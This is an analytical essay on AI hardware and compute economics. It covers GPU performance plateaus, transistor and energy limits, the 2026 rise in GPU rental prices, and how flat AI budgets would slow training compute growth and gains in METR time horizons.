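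Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when shrinking transistors will stop making GPUs faster. It relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to their process size and number of cores (units that work in parallel). It extends the trends in both until process size reaches a physical limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors, which also has a limit. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and GPUs stop getting faster around 2033. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

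These dates are less reliable than they look because Epoch AI used process names as a stand-in for transistor size, since the two had moved together in the past. TSMC's names now run from N2, for 2 nm, to A13, for 1.3 nm. If these were real lengths, A13 would fit about 2.4 times as many transistors as N2 into the same area, but TSMC has announced gains totaling only about 1.3 times. Process names will therefore reach 0.7 nm well before transistor sizes do.

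The model also excludes dedicated matrix circuits and chips stacked in three dimensions. The H100 had already reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers using matrix circuits. The plateau applies to a kind of arithmetic that AI developers have largely stopped using.

The chip industry has pushed back its own forecasts for shrinking transistors. IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016), part of a roadmap that chip engineers draw up jointly, predicted that shrinking would end around 2024, when gates would be 24 nm apart, leaving no room for the electrical contacts between them. The 2022 edition, which Epoch AI quotes, moved the end to around 2028. A later edition delays one of the smallest planned dimensions from 2028 to 2033, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

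The spacing of the gates suggests that, at least on this dimension, the limit has moved back because chips have been shrinking more slowly. The 2022 roadmap, as Ho and colleagues report, has the spacing falling only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037, so the industry wouldn't come near the 24 nm it had once planned for 2024. The essay is more optimistic, and holds that the record fits the view that engineers keep pushing back the limit as well as it fits a plateau.

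TSMC's plans are consistent with a slowdown. *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026) reports that the company's N2 process was in production by April 2026. TSMC expects N2's successor, A14, to enter production in 2028 and fit over 20% more logic, the circuits that calculate, into a given area. That is a gain of 6 or 7% a year, compared with 41% a year if density doubled every two years. TSMC plans to follow A14 in 2029 with A13, which would reduce the area by another 6%.

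Power efficiency improves more than density. A14 uses up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, an efficiency gain of up to 1.43-fold in about three years. The 40% annual trend would give a 2.74-fold gain over three years. To stay on trend, designers would need another factor of 1.9 from other sources, and the same again over the following three years.

Memory on the processor is especially hard to shrink. Chips hold the data they are using in SRAM, the fast memory that makes the 5-picojoule fetches possible. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the SRAM cell in TSMC's improved 3 nm process is the same size as in its 5 nm process, and that TSMC and Intel claim just under 20% more SRAM density for their next generation. If SRAM fills half of a chip and stops shrinking, a 23% increase in logic density makes the whole chip only about 10% denser.

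There are signs that SRAM density could improve. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports that A14 increases the density of whole chips by about as much as logic density, which would be hard to achieve if SRAM didn't get denser too. SemiWiki has forecast that manufacturers would begin stacking transistors around 2029, nearly halving the size of SRAM cells. But TSMC has announced A13 and A12 for 2029, and both are versions of A14, so a stacked design would have to come later or from a competitor.

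TSMC has at least one option in reserve, which is High-NA EUV, the newest machines for printing finer patterns. It doesn't plan to use them for any process through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The same roadmap delays the A16 process to 2027, so announced dates can slip even when demand is very strong.

For buyers on a fixed budget, density matters less than the cost of each transistor, which may have stopped falling long ago. Semiconductor Digest reports that Milind Shah of Google told engineers at a 2023 conference that this cost had stopped falling at the 28 nm process and stayed flat since. Asterisk dates the stall to 2011 and shows costs rising afterwards. Dally's comparison also begins with a 28 nm chip, so if Shah is right, AI chips achieved their thousandfold gain without cheaper transistors, because designers got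 far more arithmetic out of each one. Cheaper transistors then wouldn't be available to improve price-performance when those design improvements run out, though sellers could lower prices once by accepting smaller margins.

### The energy limit

Electricity eventually limits how cheap computing can become, even if chips cost nothing. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient conventional digital chips could get by adding up two costs:

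energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors, where Q is the heat released each time a transistor switches and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy for charging the wires between them, where C is the electrical capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire per transistor and V is the voltage. The formula assumes one wire for each switch. Lowering the voltage is especially valuable because the charging energy depends on its square, but transistors no longer switch reliably at very low voltages.

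None of the limits on these quantities is known precisely, so Ho and colleagues drew random combinations of values from a wide range for each, such as 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V. Their central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They divide this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit arithmetic, again assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, and get about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

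At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years, so energy efficiency would reach the limit in the late 2030s. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s. If the energy used per operation grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the remaining gain would be four times as large.

AI chips clearly have some waste to remove. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, whereas a bare multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors are there for 16-bit work, it uses about ten times the minimum. A small Nvidia test chip that Dally describes does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about 17 times the H100's best 8-bit figure. But it runs at a low voltage, which generally makes a chip slower, so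 that it does less work per dollar of silicon.

Electricity was still a small part of the cost of AI computing in 2023. An H100 sold for $30,000, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. At those prices, cheaper chips alone could make computing at most 11 times cheaper, because the electricity would still have to be paid for. If efficiency also improved 207-fold, the maximum gain would be about 2,300 times. On these central estimates, physical limits allow a hundredfold gain in price-performance, provided that chips become more efficient as well as cheaper.

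The calculation covers only conventional chips, in which the energy stored in each switch turns into heat. Reversible, analog and optical designs could in principle exceed the limit.

### Would chip progress slow along with AI spending?

Shrinking transistors has required an ever larger research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from a simple relationship:

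yearly growth in density = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on equipment counts too. Transistor density grew steadily for decades, by about 35% a year (in natural logarithms, or a doubling every two years). Over the same period, research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Chip makers kept density growing at a steady rate only by expanding research about as fast as productivity fell.

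A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether it should surprise anyone that chip improvements require ever more research. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so one more doubling added far more transistors than a doubling did then. This is a fair point about what counts as an idea, but chip buyers benefit from percentage improvements, which depend on somebody paying for more research each year.

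If AI companies stopped increasing what they spend on chips, the money for research might stop growing as well. Such spending was still rising in late 2026, so the effect has to be estimated. Suppose that price-performance follows the same pattern as density, with research getting harder in proportion to the progress already made. If research effort stays constant from now on, then

gain after t years = (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b)

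where g is the initial growth rate and b is the rate at which progress makes further progress harder. A 30% yearly gain gives g = 0.26, and the density figures give b = 0.068 ÷ 0.35, or 0.19. After ten years price-performance would have risen about 8-fold instead of 14-fold, and its growth would have slowed from 30% to 19% a year. A tenfold gain would take 11 years instead of nearly nine, and a hundredfold gain 28 years instead of under 18. If research effort halved at the outset, the ten-year gain would be only about threefold.

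This slowdown is milder than under Wright's law, which predicts a 2.5-fold gain over ten years if output is flat. The research estimate seems more realistic for a freeze in spending, since a company with constant revenue can keep employing the same engineers. But its value of b comes from transistor density, and nobody has measured whether redesigning AI chips gets harder at the same rate.

Long development times would delay the effect. TSMC announced its A14, A13 and A12 processes three years before their planned production dates. If spending had levelled off at the end of 2026, most of the research behind the processes due by 2029 would already have been under way. A manufacturer might build fewer factories for them but would have little reason to abandon nearly finished designs.

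Makers of phone and car chips, which use the same processes, would also keep paying for manufacturing research. This helps less as more of the research money comes from AI, and AI's share grows as long as AI spending grows faster than the rest of the market.

However, phones and cars would support better manufacturing, which has recently contributed least to AI chips, accounting for a factor of about three in Dally's breakdown. Number formats and matrix instructions brought far larger gains. The makers of phone chips also have little reason to develop very large packages or high-bandwidth memory for data centres. But design research can be cheap compared with a new manufacturing process. The Nvidia research team that helped to produce the thousandfold gain has just over 300 people, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*. Many more engineers turn such research into products, but a company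 with flat sales could probably still afford both. Customers on fixed budgets would also give it a strong reason to keep lowering the cost of each operation.

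## Why did renting AI chips become dearer in 2026, and what would a slowdown do to prices?

Hourly rents for Nvidia's main AI chips rose over 2026. Even the A100, which dates from 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January. Prices depend on scarcity as well as technology, so buyers may not pay less when chip makers cut the cost of a computing operation. For the same reason, a slump in demand could make computing cheaper within months, without any new chip.

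### What a buyer pays for

By one estimate, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia chips costs about $50 billion to build. About $22 billion of this goes to Nvidia, $12 billion to other computing equipment, and the remaining $16 billion or so to buildings, cooling and power supply. Nvidia pays for manufacturing and memory out of its share and keeps the rest as margin. Companies that rent chips also pay the owner's margin, which rises and falls with demand.

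Scarcity can affect prices more than all of these costs do. In the autumn of 2026, a system built on Nvidia's B300 chip sold for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls bar it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

Rents can differ greatly from costs too. *gpu depreciation*, a compilation of price records, spreads a $40,000 purchase of an H100 over six years and assumes that customers rent it 85% of the time, which works out to about $0.90 per rented hour. At a rent of $1.70, typical of one-year contracts in October 2025, the owner had $0.80 left for electricity, space, staff, interest and profit. At the $2.95 quoted in late November 2026, the owner had $2.05 left, although the purchase cost was the same.

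### The rise in rents

Rents had been falling before that. An H100 cost around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. This is a weak source, but the figure fits the shortage at the time. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that most of the industry expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, bases this figure on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

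Two start-ups, Silicon Data and Ornn, publish rival indexes of AI chip rental prices. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports Silicon Data's prices up to August, and the investor Tunguz tracked the B200, a Blackwell chip, on Ornn's index in the spring.

| Index | Chip | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | 38% |
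| Silicon Data | H100 | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) | about 50% |
| Silicon Data | B200 | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) | 10–20% |
| Ornn | B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | 114% |

Rents were still high late in the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices for 28 November of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, without naming the index. The H200's price had risen 14.7% in a week. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that month that some customers were renewing multi-year contracts for chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original rent, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. In Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, an Indian cloud company puts the increase at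 50–70% for renewals of one-year H100 contracts. Both companies benefit if chips seem scarce, but their figures broadly agree with the indexes.

According to figures in Dally's talks, the B200's peak speed is about 2.5 times the H100's in the same number format. On 28 November it cost 3.2 times as much to rent, so at those prices the newer chip provided over 20% less peak speed per dollar. For some work, its faster memory would have been worth the difference.

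### Why the published figures disagree

In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a comparison based on Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reports that rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives rises of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100.

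The Russian article most likely mislabels figures from a different comparison as rises since January. Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with what they would have been if they had fallen in a straight line over a six-year chip life, and found them 9% to 143% higher. Those are exactly the lowest and highest figures in the article. But this mix-up can't be the whole explanation. If both comparisons began in January, each gap above the line should be larger than the corresponding rise. This is true of the H100 but not of the H200, so the start dates or price readings must differ as well.

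Differences between the indexes are a bigger problem. Ornn's index tracks spot prices, which customers pay to rent capacity at short notice, and uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Spot customers compete for whatever capacity the large contracts leave over, so a few urgent buyers can move the price a lot. In May, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and fell back while Silicon Data's rose gently, and both ended near $2.63, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Spot and contract prices can even move in opposite directions. In the first quarter, Ornn's H100 price dipped about 23% below its January level while SemiAnalysis recorded rising contract prices.

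Advertised prices also differ from the prices in completed deals, because sellers seldom change their advertisements and renters don't have to pay the listed price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median price in 36 advertisements was $3.53.

Large customers pay less than the widely reported spot prices. In *How Large is the AI Circle?*, Tunguz compares a B200 spot price of $8.77 on 20 October with two figures he derived from filings by SpaceX, which rents out AI computing. SpaceX had negotiated about $5.27 per chip-hour, but its revenue was only $2.44. The price-reporting agency Platts began daily assessments in December, but these cover only spot prices, and most deals are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы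 стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

The estimate that H100 rental prices rose by between a third and a half is fairly reliable, because several methods give similar results. The H200 and B200 clearly became more expensive to rent too, but a doubling of spot prices doesn't mean that the average customer paid twice as much. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm led Ornn's seed funding round, so the firm also has a financial interest in the matter.

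### What pushed rents up

The usual explanation is that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, outgrew the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure both supply and demand. It estimated supply by assuming that one large open model, Kimi K2.6, ran on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The time a chip takes to read a request depends mostly on its arithmetic speed, while the time it takes to write the answer depends mostly on its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculated both times, then adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth.

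The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as long sessions with coding agents can. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. Capacity for short requests was five times the upper estimate of demand, but at those rates demand would catch up in about 18 months. For long requests, the upper estimate was already eight times capacity.

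The supply figures, which rest on chip sales and tests, are much firmer than the demand figures. Epoch AI estimated the level of demand by extrapolating from heavy users at companies such as Apple and Meta to software engineers worldwide. It estimated the growth in demand from Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers. Those counts mix cheap small models with expensive large ones, so tenfold growth in tokens need not mean tenfold growth in computing. Epoch AI called its own estimates highly uncertain. The further rise in rents after May is consistent with them, though other causes were also pushing rents up.

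A shortage of memory was one reason renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated from market data that contract prices for two common types of memory would reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects, though it is unknown how much capacity the cancellations removed. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, but in late November it rented for 2.3 times as much. This suggests that customers were especially short of memory, although the premium could also reflect a thin market for one model.

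Limits on factories and power are harder to connect to rents. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, describes them in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory makers lacked clean rooms for new production lines, and gas turbine makers couldn't suddenly multiply their output after a decade of flat demand. Chip factories need to run nearly full to make money, so their owners are slow to build for demand that may not last. These constraints plausibly held back supply, but none of the rental indexes can separate their effect from that of rising demand.

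Fear of scarcity may have pushed rental prices up further. SemiAnalysis found that customers were keeping chips because they doubted they could get them back, and that cloud companies were ordering early to beat the next price rise. Tunguz adds that each major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 prices, but this is weak evidence because companies released models so often.

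Higher chip rental prices didn't make all AI more expensive to use. Kress also told investors that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Better software and smaller models produce more tokens per hour of computing, so customers could pay less per token while cloud companies paid more per hour. Some AI companies also rationed use instead of raising prices, so their prices didn't reflect the full shortage.

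### What would happen if demand fell?

Rents could fall much faster than they rose. Once an owner has paid for a chip, renting it out at any price above its running cost is better than leaving it idle. Electricity for an H100 costs about 7 cents an hour at the prices used earlier. If the rest of the server, cooling, space and staff bring the running cost to 50 cents an hour, rent could fall by more than 80% from $2.95 before the owner would switch the chip off.

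The fall from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025 was almost as large, even though AI demand grew over that period. The two prices come from different parts of the market, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rents can collapse once supply catches up with demand. But if a shortage of chips caused the slowdown, rents would stay high.

Many customers would not benefit from lower prices until their contracts ended. AI laboratories often sign for four or five years, and smaller companies had begun to accept three-year contracts to protect themselves from further price rises. Cloud companies have also borrowed heavily to buy chips. *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* describes sharply higher borrowing costs at CoreWeave, one of the largest. If such companies failed, their creditors could sell the chips to owners with much less debt, who could afford to charge less.

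Very low rents wouldn't last, because nobody would buy new chips to rent out at a loss. Once the old chips wore out or became too inefficient, rents would have to cover the price of replacements. Any lasting fall in rents would therefore depend on how far sellers cut the price of new systems.

### How large is the one-off gain from lower margins?

If a share s of the cost of a data centre is margin that competition could remove, then

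gain in compute per dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Published guesses for s run from about 25%, which gives 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, to about 60%, which gives 2.5 times.

The high guess is based on a cost breakdown of an H100 data centre, which comes to about $49,000 per chip. Of this, $33,800 is for the server, about $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. If 90% of the server's price were margin, sellers could cut the price by about $30,400, or 62% of the total. The low guess is based on a one-gigawatt data centre costing $50 billion, of which only 44% goes to Nvidia. If Nvidia's margin is 75% of its sales, removing all of it would save 33% of the total. A saving of 25% would leave Nvidia with a margin of about 42%, which seems more realistic for a company with competitors.

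Much of the disagreement is about the cost of buildings. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, a building cost of $5,000 per chip equals $3.3 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of the $16 billion in the other estimate. Using the higher figure in the H100 breakdown raises the total to about $68,000 per chip and, with the 90% margin unchanged, lowers the avoidable share from 62% to 45%. That margin is also hard to believe for a whole server, because the maker has to buy the memory and other parts.

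A gain of 1.3- to 1.8-fold is therefore more plausible than 2.5-fold, and 1.5-fold is a reasonable central guess. The range equals one to a little over two years of improvement at the usual 30% a year. Google would gain less because it designs its own chips and already avoids much of Nvidia's margin. A buyer starting from the inflated prices of late 2026 could gain more, since memory and server makers had widened their margins too. But part of that gain would only return prices to their earlier trend, and a forecast that starts from normal launch prices shouldn't count that part again.

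Thinner margins would also leave chip makers less to spend on research. If they halved that research, buyers would lose more over ten years than they would get from a 1.5-fold gain, going by the earlier estimate from transistor density.

### The fibre glut of 2001

Commentators often compare AI data centres with the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. The largest projects, by companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost about $10–14 billion each, or $19–26 billion in 2025 money. Internet traffic grew quickly, but much more slowly than the builders had assumed, and better equipment at the ends of each cable multiplied the data each fibre could carry, so most of the new fibre lay unused. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and investors bought networks for a small fraction of their construction cost.

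The glut made long-distance data transmission cheap, but the connection to each home stayed expensive. Internet companies were among those that benefited. Google was looking for unused fibre by 2005, the year YouTube opened, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Some of the best-known uses of cheap capacity thus appeared four to six years after the crash, and they took longer to reach most households.

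AI chips can't sit idle for as long as fibre could. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owners could raise its capacity later by replacing the equipment at the ends. *Selling ice, pricing time* (marketstack) objects to the comparison because a chip has to earn back its cost before better ones undercut it. After five years at the usual rates of improvement, new chips would offer 3.7 times the speed per dollar and over five times the work per unit of electricity. According to ARPU, the cloud company Scaleway turned down a customer's offer of a couple of thousand old V100 chips for free, because buying H100s was cheaper once energy and space were counted. Bitcoin-mining machines became uneconomic even faster, after 16 months by an estimate cited in *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025), although their owners' accounts assumed five years.

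Old AI chips have lasted better than this. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes the head of a cloud company that was still using chips its accounts valued at zero. But owners can easily keep old chips busy during a shortage, and a glut would make that harder. Chips would hold their value longer, though, if the stall slowed the arrival of better ones.

The buildings and power connections are more like the fibre. They make up about a third of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt and can serve several generations of chips. A later buyer who got them almost free would pay $34 billion for the same computing, so a dollar would buy nearly 1.5 times as much as at the original cost. If Nvidia's prices also fell by the amount in the low guess, the cost would be about $21.5 billion, and a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much.

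## If spending stops growing, how fast would compute and capability still grow?

A crash could make compute two or three times cheaper, but only once. After that, developers on fixed budgets would depend on better chips, and their training compute would grow by about 30 or 40% a year instead of four- or fivefold. The effect on capability is harder to estimate, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

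### Why training runs have grown

Training compute depends on how fast each chip works, how many chips a developer uses and how long they run. Epoch AI measured how quickly each has grown since 2018 in the largest training runs.

| Factor | Yearly multiple | 80% range | Natural logarithm | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
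| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |

The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of growth is its share of that sum. Percentage growth rates would give the wrong shares. The logarithms sum to 1.29, and faster chips contribute 0.34 of that, or about 27%.

Together the three multiples give growth of 3.65-fold a year. This is less than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack at least one of the three figures. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. The shares also depend on the choice of models. If Epoch AI counts the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips explains 48% of the growth.

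Even 27% overstates how much of the growth would continue if budgets were frozen. Faster chips usually cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget couldn't keep buying the same number. The relevant measure is price-performance, which has risen about 30% a year. On the logarithmic scale, that is only 18% of the growth in training compute.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training accounts for a third of the growth, and it has to stop even if budgets keep rising. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but the developer then has to use older chips and older methods. For a run of L years,

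effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL)

where g is the yearly growth of hardware and methods combined, in logarithms. This is largest when L = 1/g. A longer run would lose more from its early start than it gained from the extra time.

Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and methods improve threefold, which makes g equal to 1.40 and the best length for a training run about 8.6 months. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach that length around May 2027. The estimates range from 6 to 14 months for the best length and from August 2025 to September 2029 for the date.

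If spending stopped growing, the best length for a training run could increase. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, g would be 0.71 and the best length would be about 17 months. But doubling the length of a run also doubles the cost of rented chips, or keeps a developer's own chips from other work for twice as long. A developer on a fixed budget could therefore gain something from longer runs, but only by giving up experiments or inference.

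### How long would the next 2,000-fold increase take?

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates how flat budgets would affect the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. He estimated that peak speed would then have risen about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

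Much of that increase comes from spending. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion each and the Abilene site would cost $22–28 billion, a rise of about 2.35-fold a year. If costs kept growing at that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considered just about plausible, and a 2030 system $770 billion, which he didn't unless AI had become far more valuable by then. He therefore assumed that budgets would stop growing after 2028. The 2028 system would have about 2,000 times the speed of GPT-4's. From then on, the largest system would improve only as fast as price-performance, for which he used 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take

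ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

and arrive around 2050.

Nesov's projection was on course in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 to 100,000 H100s. By the autumn of 2026, that trend reaches the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which is what Nesov expected at Abilene.

One commenter objected that growth wouldn't slow as much as Nesov expected. The commenter guessed that factories would still make 1.3 times as much AI silicon each year and that each unit of it would become 1.2 times as fast, so available compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov accepted that rate as plausible, but derived it from budgets instead of chip supply, assuming that budgets would rise about 10% a year as AI spread through the economy and the largest AI companies became richer. At that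 rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045, five years earlier than if spending didn't grow.

| Growth after 2028 | Yearly multiple | Years to 2,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets, chips improving 20% a year | 1.20 | 42 |
| Flat budgets, chips improving 30% a year | 1.30 | 29 |
| Flat budgets, chips improving 40% a year (Nesov) | 1.40 | 23 |
| Budgets up 10% a year, chips improving 30% | 1.43 | 21 |
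| Budgets up 10% a year, chips improving 40% | 1.54 | 18 |
| Nesov's estimate of the 2022–2026 trend | 3.55 | 6 |

Slow growth in budgets seems more likely than none. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. Nesov had guessed that the most successful AI companies might earn around $100 billion a year if AI didn't get much better than it was in 2025. The two companies have passed that figure together, though with better models than he had in mind. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share, so the total is rough.)

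The assumption about chips could be too optimistic because, as another commenter pointed out, chip makers' research budgets might level off along with AI spending. If research effort stays constant, the earlier estimate from transistor density implies that a 2,000-fold gain would take about 50 years, even with growth starting at 40% a year. Competition could also reduce profit margins, but that would matter much less, since a 1.5-fold gain saves only about 14 months at 40% a year.

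Nesov didn't particularly expect his scenario to happen. It requires that reinforcement learning fail to produce new general abilities and that no other breakthrough arrive before 2045. The rise in capability since reasoning models appeared is evidence against the first condition.

### From compute to time horizons

A forecast of compute growth isn't enough to predict how fast AI would improve. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to connect compute growth to AI progress using the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on over a hundred software tasks.

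Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. If the relationship is a power law, then in logarithms

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

They then need to know what makes A grow. They borrow an equation from the economics of research, and assume that the scarce input is the compute that researchers use for experiments, E:

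growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up progress, with a strength λ, while past progress makes further progress harder, with a strength β. The constant k sets the scale. A can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ × growth of E = β × growth of A. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow as fast as total research compute, and

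growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Every term except the last is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Slower compute growth limits capability through both smaller training runs and slower discovery of new methods.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, so with methods fixed, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, which fits these estimates reasonably well.

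### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

If the relationship between horizon and training compute is a power law, models that share the same methods should fall on a straight line when the two are plotted on logarithmic scales. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 allow such a test, because each family has models of several sizes trained in much the same way. Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred the horizons from benchmark results. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

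Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with a single shared slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same data, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

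This is decent evidence for one part of the theory. It comes from only two model families, as the paper acknowledges, and some of the bend remained after the adjustment. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also can't show whether better methods depend on experimental compute, because it deliberately holds methods fixed. An estimate of algorithmic progress from the same data, about 3.5-fold a year, agrees with earlier work, but its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

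### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues projected compute using OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which *The Information* published in September 2025. They assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as it did in the last forecast year. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

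On this path, AI reaches 50% reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a person a month. It would have done so in 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because less of the progress towards it comes before the slowdown.

If returns diminish as the better-fitting curve implies, the delays get longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

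Spending still rises in OpenAI's forecast, but the same formula gives a rough answer for a complete freeze. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, horizons would grow at the same rate, doubling every 2.6 years. A tenfold longer horizon would take nearly nine years instead of just under two.

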